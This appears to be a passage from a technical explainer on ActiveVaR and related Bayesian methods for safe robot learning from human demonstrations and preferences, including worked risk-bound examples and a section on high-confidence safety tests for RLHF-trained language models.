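The re-test covered only small grids. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues combined ActiveVaR with their neural-network version of Bayesian IRL and tested it on Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. Its state has eight numbers, including position, velocity and tilt. The learner began with one demonstration, chose from 100 candidate states, and received ten steps of expert control from each state it picked. Over ten runs, ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG both did much better than random choice, the only baseline. ActiveVaR can therefore work well outside gridworlds when the inference method scales to larger problems.

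### Where the riskiest state is the wrong one to ask about

Bajgar and colleagues also describe a simple task in which ActiveVaR chooses the less useful query. In state A, one action earns +2 and the other −2, and both lead to state B. In state B, one action earns +10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The robot is given these amounts but not which action earns which, and every combination is equally likely. It may start in either state.

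Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the teacher's answers are always right. A robot that starts in B loses 0 or 20, with equal probability. If it starts in A, it loses 0 or 4 there, plus 0.9 times the loss in B, so its total loss is 0, 4, 18 or 22, each with probability 25%. The 0.9-VaR is 22 for A and 20 for B, so ActiveVaR queries A. The table shows the effect of each query.

| | Before asking | After asking about A | After asking about B |
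|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9-VaR from A | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.9-VaR from B | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected loss, averaged over both starts | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1 |

Asking about B is much better, even by ActiveVaR's own measure, because it reduces the highest VaR from 22 to 4, while asking about A reduces it only to 20. ActiveVaR wrongly chooses A because the loss from A includes the possible mistake in B, which a question about A cannot correct.

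The example works only if γ is above 0.8 and α is above 0.75. Otherwise, either 4 + 20γ is no more than 20, or α is too low for VaR to pick up the loss of 22 (4 + 20γ at γ = 0.9), which has a probability of only 25%. The published VaR figures, 2 + 10γ and 10, are half the correct ones, but the order of the states is the same. The paper also gives the initial expected loss as 6 + 10γ, but the sum it comes from equals 6 + 5γ, or 10.5 at γ = 0.9.

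In this task the error causes only a short delay. After the answer about A, state B has the higher VaR, so ActiveVaR asks about it next, and the robot has learned everything after two questions. The order matters if the teacher leaves after one answer. The delay could also be longer in tasks with many decisions in a row.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest replacing the loss with immediate regret. The 0.9-VaR is then 4 for A and 20 for B, so the robot asks about B first. They did not test this version of ActiveVaR. This version would not remove the danger in the hallway example either. The VaR of immediate regret is zero in the hallway and in every room, so the robot would stop asking. Despite their objection, they call ActiveVaR "a strong option" and say that their experiments confirm it.

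### Choosing the environment instead of the state

All these methods choose questions within one environment, and ActiveVaR also measures loss in that environment. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour there, the robot has no reason to distinguish them, but they may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates the task. A robotics lab, for example, can change an object's weight or friction much more easily than it can collect another demonstration.

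Villin and colleagues' algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that should provide the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Like ActiveVaR, it aims to limit the worst case, but it defines the worst case as the largest loss in any environment under the true reward, while ActiveVaR uses a quantile of the loss over plausible rewards. They prove that, after the first phase, this largest loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

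In the paper's experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. With 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the cells within reach have the same reward. Choosing between environments did not help when they all revealed the same information.

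Villin and colleagues did not compare their method with ActiveVaR and tested it only on small tasks with a finite number of states. ActiveVaR's table-setting robot had already done something similar to their method on a small scale, since it used a new arrangement of the objects on the table for each question.

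## How does it fit the Niekum group's work on safe learning from people?

ActiveVaR is one part of a longer effort to find out how far anyone can trust a robot that has only people's behaviour to tell it what they want. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, divided the task into three problems, using a hospital robot that arrives from the factory with a policy for lifting an average patient:

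- **Policy evaluation.** Before the robot lifts a patient with a back injury, an experienced carer demonstrates the lift, and the robot estimates how much worse its factory policy could be.
- **Policy improvement.** If the factory policy could be too much worse, the robot uses the same demonstrations to find a safer one.
- **Demonstration sufficiency.** If the new policy still isn't safe enough, the carer gives more demonstrations until the robot can tell that it has seen enough.

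All three definitions use the α-VaR bound on policy loss that Brown and Niekum had just developed. Evaluation means computing the bound, improvement means finding a policy with a lower α-VaR, and sufficiency means checking whether the α-VaR is below ε.

In their small test of sufficiency, the VaR bounds fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations. A worst-case bound needed a third demonstration, although the third added no information about the reward. The robot in this test took whatever demonstration came next. A year later, ActiveVaR let the robot choose the demonstration, so it belongs mainly to the third problem.

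### Judging a policy

The 2017 method has to solve an MDP for every reward function it considers, which rules out tasks where the robot learns from images. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, a talk at a NeurIPS workshop, listed "scalable reward inference in the absence of models" among the field's recent developments. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, achieved it by asking the teacher for different information. In their algorithm, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the teacher ranks trajectories instead of only demonstrating good ones. The probability that the teacher prefers trajectory j to trajectory i is

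P(j preferred to i | R) = exp(β · R(j)) / (exp(β · R(i)) + exp(β · R(j)))

Here R(i) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory i, and β represents confidence in the teacher's rankings. The formula resembles the softmax in Bayesian IRL, but it uses sums of rewards instead of Q-values. Adding up rewards along a recorded trajectory requires no planning.

A neural network also reduces each game screen to 64 features. It is trained beforehand on tasks such as predicting the next screen, and then stays fixed. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the algorithm can total the features of each demonstration once and reuse the totals for every set of weights it tries. With 66 preferences, it drew 100,000 posterior samples for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours for a single sample. In all five games that Brown and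 colleagues tried in 2020, the learned policies scored higher on average than the best demonstration.

In small gridworlds, standard Bayesian IRL learned much more than Bayesian REX from optimal demonstrations when it had more than five of them, while Bayesian REX did better with ranked, imperfect ones. Bayesian REX is fast because it skips the optimal returns that Bayesian IRL computes along the way. ActiveVaR needs those returns, so it doesn't get the same speedup. For Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues therefore put a lower bound on a policy's return, taken at the 5th percentile of the posterior, instead of an upper bound on its loss.

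This bound can expose a policy that exploits errors in the learned reward. In the game Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps and scores zero. The posterior predicted a mean return of 102.5 for this policy, compared with 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. But its 5th-percentile return was −1557.1, far below all the others.

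The bound was less reliable in Breakout. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th-percentile return of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of the weakest policy that played. The policy with by far the highest true score, 401, had the worst bound, −370.2. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings left open the possibility that playing so differently was bad. Brown and colleagues then added one game from the idle policy and one from the high-scoring policy to the ranking, which lowered the idle policy's bound to −13.5 and raised the other's to 289.1. This resembles ActiveVaR's critique queries, which also show the teacher what a risky policy does, except that the researchers chose the two games themselves.

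In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short "driver's test" that a person could give to any robot that had finished learning. A robot passes if its policy loses at most ε in every state under the person's reward. ActiveVaR can only estimate these losses, because the robot doesn't know the person's reward.

In ActiveVaR, a robot that is still learning asks a person questions, using each answer to update its beliefs and choose the next question. The driver's test is for a finished robot, which answers questions whose right answers the examiner already knows. The robot learns nothing from the test, and the same questions can be used for every robot. The examiner only has to determine whether the robot's reward function leads to acceptable behaviour, not what that function is.

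The exact version of the test assumes that the robot and the person share the same features, and that the robot acts optimally for some weighted sum of them. Wherever the person considers one action better than another, the robot's weights must satisfy an inequality. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the examiner can drop them. In a gridworld with a goal worth 50, land worth −1 and water worth −50, the examiner only needs to check whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

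The assumption of optimal behaviour is essential. If an examiner can only ask a black-box robot what it would do in a given state, no number of right answers proves that the robot is aligned, because it may act differently the next time it is in that state.

In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the method picked six questions from 100 preferences and classified every robot correctly. In a study with real people's preferences, the test was right only 72% of the time. That is too low for a safety test, though the study was only an initial pilot.

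Brown and colleagues also proved that a test with two queries can verify alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward. By comparison, known methods for learning another agent's reward need a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But for each of the two queries, the robot must provide its entire policy in an environment specially built by the examiner, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

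### Improving a policy

The 2017 answer to policy improvement was to change one action at a time for as long as the VaR bound kept falling. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced this search with a method called BROIL, which optimizes the whole policy against the posterior at once. It maximizes

λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR(return)

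The mean is over the sampled rewards, and CVaR (Conditional Value-at-Risk) is the average return in the worst cases. The robot ignores risk when λ = 1 and considers only the worst cases when λ = 0.

The 0.95-VaR is only the loss at which the worst 5% of cases begin, while CVaR is the average loss across those cases. If a policy has a 3% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing, its VaR is zero, but its CVaR is 60 because the loss occurs in three fifths of the worst 5%. If the possible loss were 1 instead of 100, the VaR would still be zero but the CVaR would be 0.6.

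Brown and colleagues reject VaR partly because it ignores the tail in this way, and partly because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. They also object that VaR is not "coherent", which requires, among other things, that combined risks never exceed the sum of the separate risks. VaR violates this requirement in the example of the ten rooms where ActiveVaR's stopping rule failed, since it is zero for each room but 10 for the average over all of them. If ActiveVaR used CVaR, each room would have a risk of 60 and the hallway a risk of 9, so it would ask about the rooms instead of getting stuck on the hallway.

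CVaR also makes the computation practical. A policy's expected return under any reward depends linearly on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so BROIL can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard and fast optimization method. Once it had the reward samples, BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one example, a policy determines when a factory replaces the parts of ageing machines. Waiting is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces any parts, while with λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier.

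The result also depends on whether the robot's return is measured on its own or against the demonstrator's. In a gridworld, one demonstration suggested that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. When BROIL optimized only the worst-case return, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be costly too and the detour crossed many of them. When BROIL measured return relative to the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never entered it. Each policy is robust by the measure it optimizes, but the two would fail under different rewards. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

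Linear programming works only when the states and actions are finite and the robot knows the transition function. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021), which Niekum did not co-author, removed these restrictions. The robot tries out its policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward, and adjusts the policy with extra weight on the rewards under which it did worst. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, those rewards count six times as much as the others, relative to their probabilities.

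Javed and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to collect trash and stay out of a grey border area, with only three pairs of ranked demonstrations to learn from. The robot collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other imitation methods. One of the five, which used Bayesian REX and optimized the mean reward, collected only 1.6. It inferred the reward in the same way as the new method, so the improvement over it probably came from hedging against bad cases. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ they tried. They also found that training could become unstable when λ was close to zero.

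### Knowing when demonstrations suffice

Trinh and colleagues, from Berkeley and the University of Utah, tested the stopping rule directly in work they presented in 2024. The team included Brown but not Cui or Niekum. The team's robot stops when the α-VaR of its loss, normalized against a random policy, is at most ε. They average the loss over starting states before taking the quantile, which avoids the failure in the ten-room example.

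They compared the VaR rule with two simpler ones. Under the first, a robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. Under the second, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy predicts all of them. In simulated gridworlds and driving, the VaR rule almost always stopped at the right time. Waiting for an unchanged policy took fewer demonstrations there but was wrong much more often. Setting demonstrations aside was about as accurate as the VaR rule, which needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations.

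The robot needed about 13% fewer states when it chose them by ActiveVaR's rule than when the simulation picked them at random, and its decisions to stop were just as accurate. This reduction is much smaller than the one in the 2018 appendix, but it comes from many gridworlds and driving tasks, whereas the appendix used a single gridworld that suited ActiveVaR. Trinh and colleagues did not test active choice in tasks with continuous states.

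They also ran a study with 11 people, who taught the robot one action at a time without knowing which stopping rule it was using. After each round, the participants rated the learned policy from 1 to 5.

| Stopping rule | Gridworld: states needed | Gridworld: rating | Driving: states needed | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy unchanged | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
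| Demonstrations set aside | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The differences in states needed were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The VaR rule had the highest average rating in both tasks, and with only 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The participants chose their own demonstrations, and the robot needed over 60% fewer of them than it had in simulation with the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked informative examples. If so, this weakens one reason for active learning, that people are bad at choosing what to show a robot. The two settings may have differed in other ways, but the drop is much larger than the 13% that ActiveVaR's rule saved over random choice. The robot never chose the questions in the study, so the results don't show whether ActiveVaR would choose better than a human teacher.

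The participants also made mistakes in 14% of their gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. In a separate simulation, Trinh and colleagues varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations. The rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and then rose further. The number of demonstrations it asked for showed no clear trend, so the robot didn't compensate for a less reliable teacher by asking for more evidence.

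Trinh and colleagues offer another stopping rule for robots that already have a usable policy, such as the hospital robot's factory policy. The robot stops when it is confident that its new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage. This percentage is the improvement divided by the old policy's return, so it has the same problem with negative returns as the percentage in the 2018 paper. If the old policy's return is −10 and the new one's is −5, the formula gives an improvement of −50%.

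### Safety tests for language models

Niekum later moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where his group has applied probabilistic safety guarantees to language models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced a version called HC-RLHF. It learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and works in three steps:

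1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a smaller set for a final safety test.
2. Train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. The estimate adds a safety margin to the measured average.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

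The bound in the last step comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = mean cost + t · (standard deviation of the costs) / √(number of prompts)

The factor t depends on δ, the accepted probability of returning an unsafe model. Suppose δ = 0.1, the limit is zero, the mean cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound is about −0.06 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.16 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

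The test uses separate prompts because a model can look safer on its training prompts than it really is. The 2017 policy improvement method had no such check, so it tended to select policies whose bounds were too low by chance.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. The proof assumes the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test uses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test catches unsafe ones.

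They also tried five cost limits, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the guarantee, failed to meet the two strictest.

Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) returned to policy improvement in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, which similarly combines optimization with a safety test. Their algorithm, POSTPI, gives guarantees about a policy's performance when human preferences are the only evidence of the true reward.

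Like the 2018 work, HC-RLHF computes a probabilistic bound before anyone uses the learned policy, and lets the user set the acceptable level of harm and the confidence required. But it learns a single cost model and treats it as correct, rather than using a posterior over rewards. Its δ therefore covers only the chance that the held-out sample was unrepresentative, like the δ in the 2017 bound. HC-RLHF has no counterpart to α, which deals with uncertainty about what people want. Testing on more prompts won't reveal a kind of harm that the cost model fails to detect.

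HC-RLHF also limits the average harmfulness of responses, so many very harmless responses can offset a few harmful ones. When the bound is too high, a robot running ActiveVaR asks about the state with the highest risk, while HC-RLHF reports that it found no solution and leaves people to decide what data to collect next.
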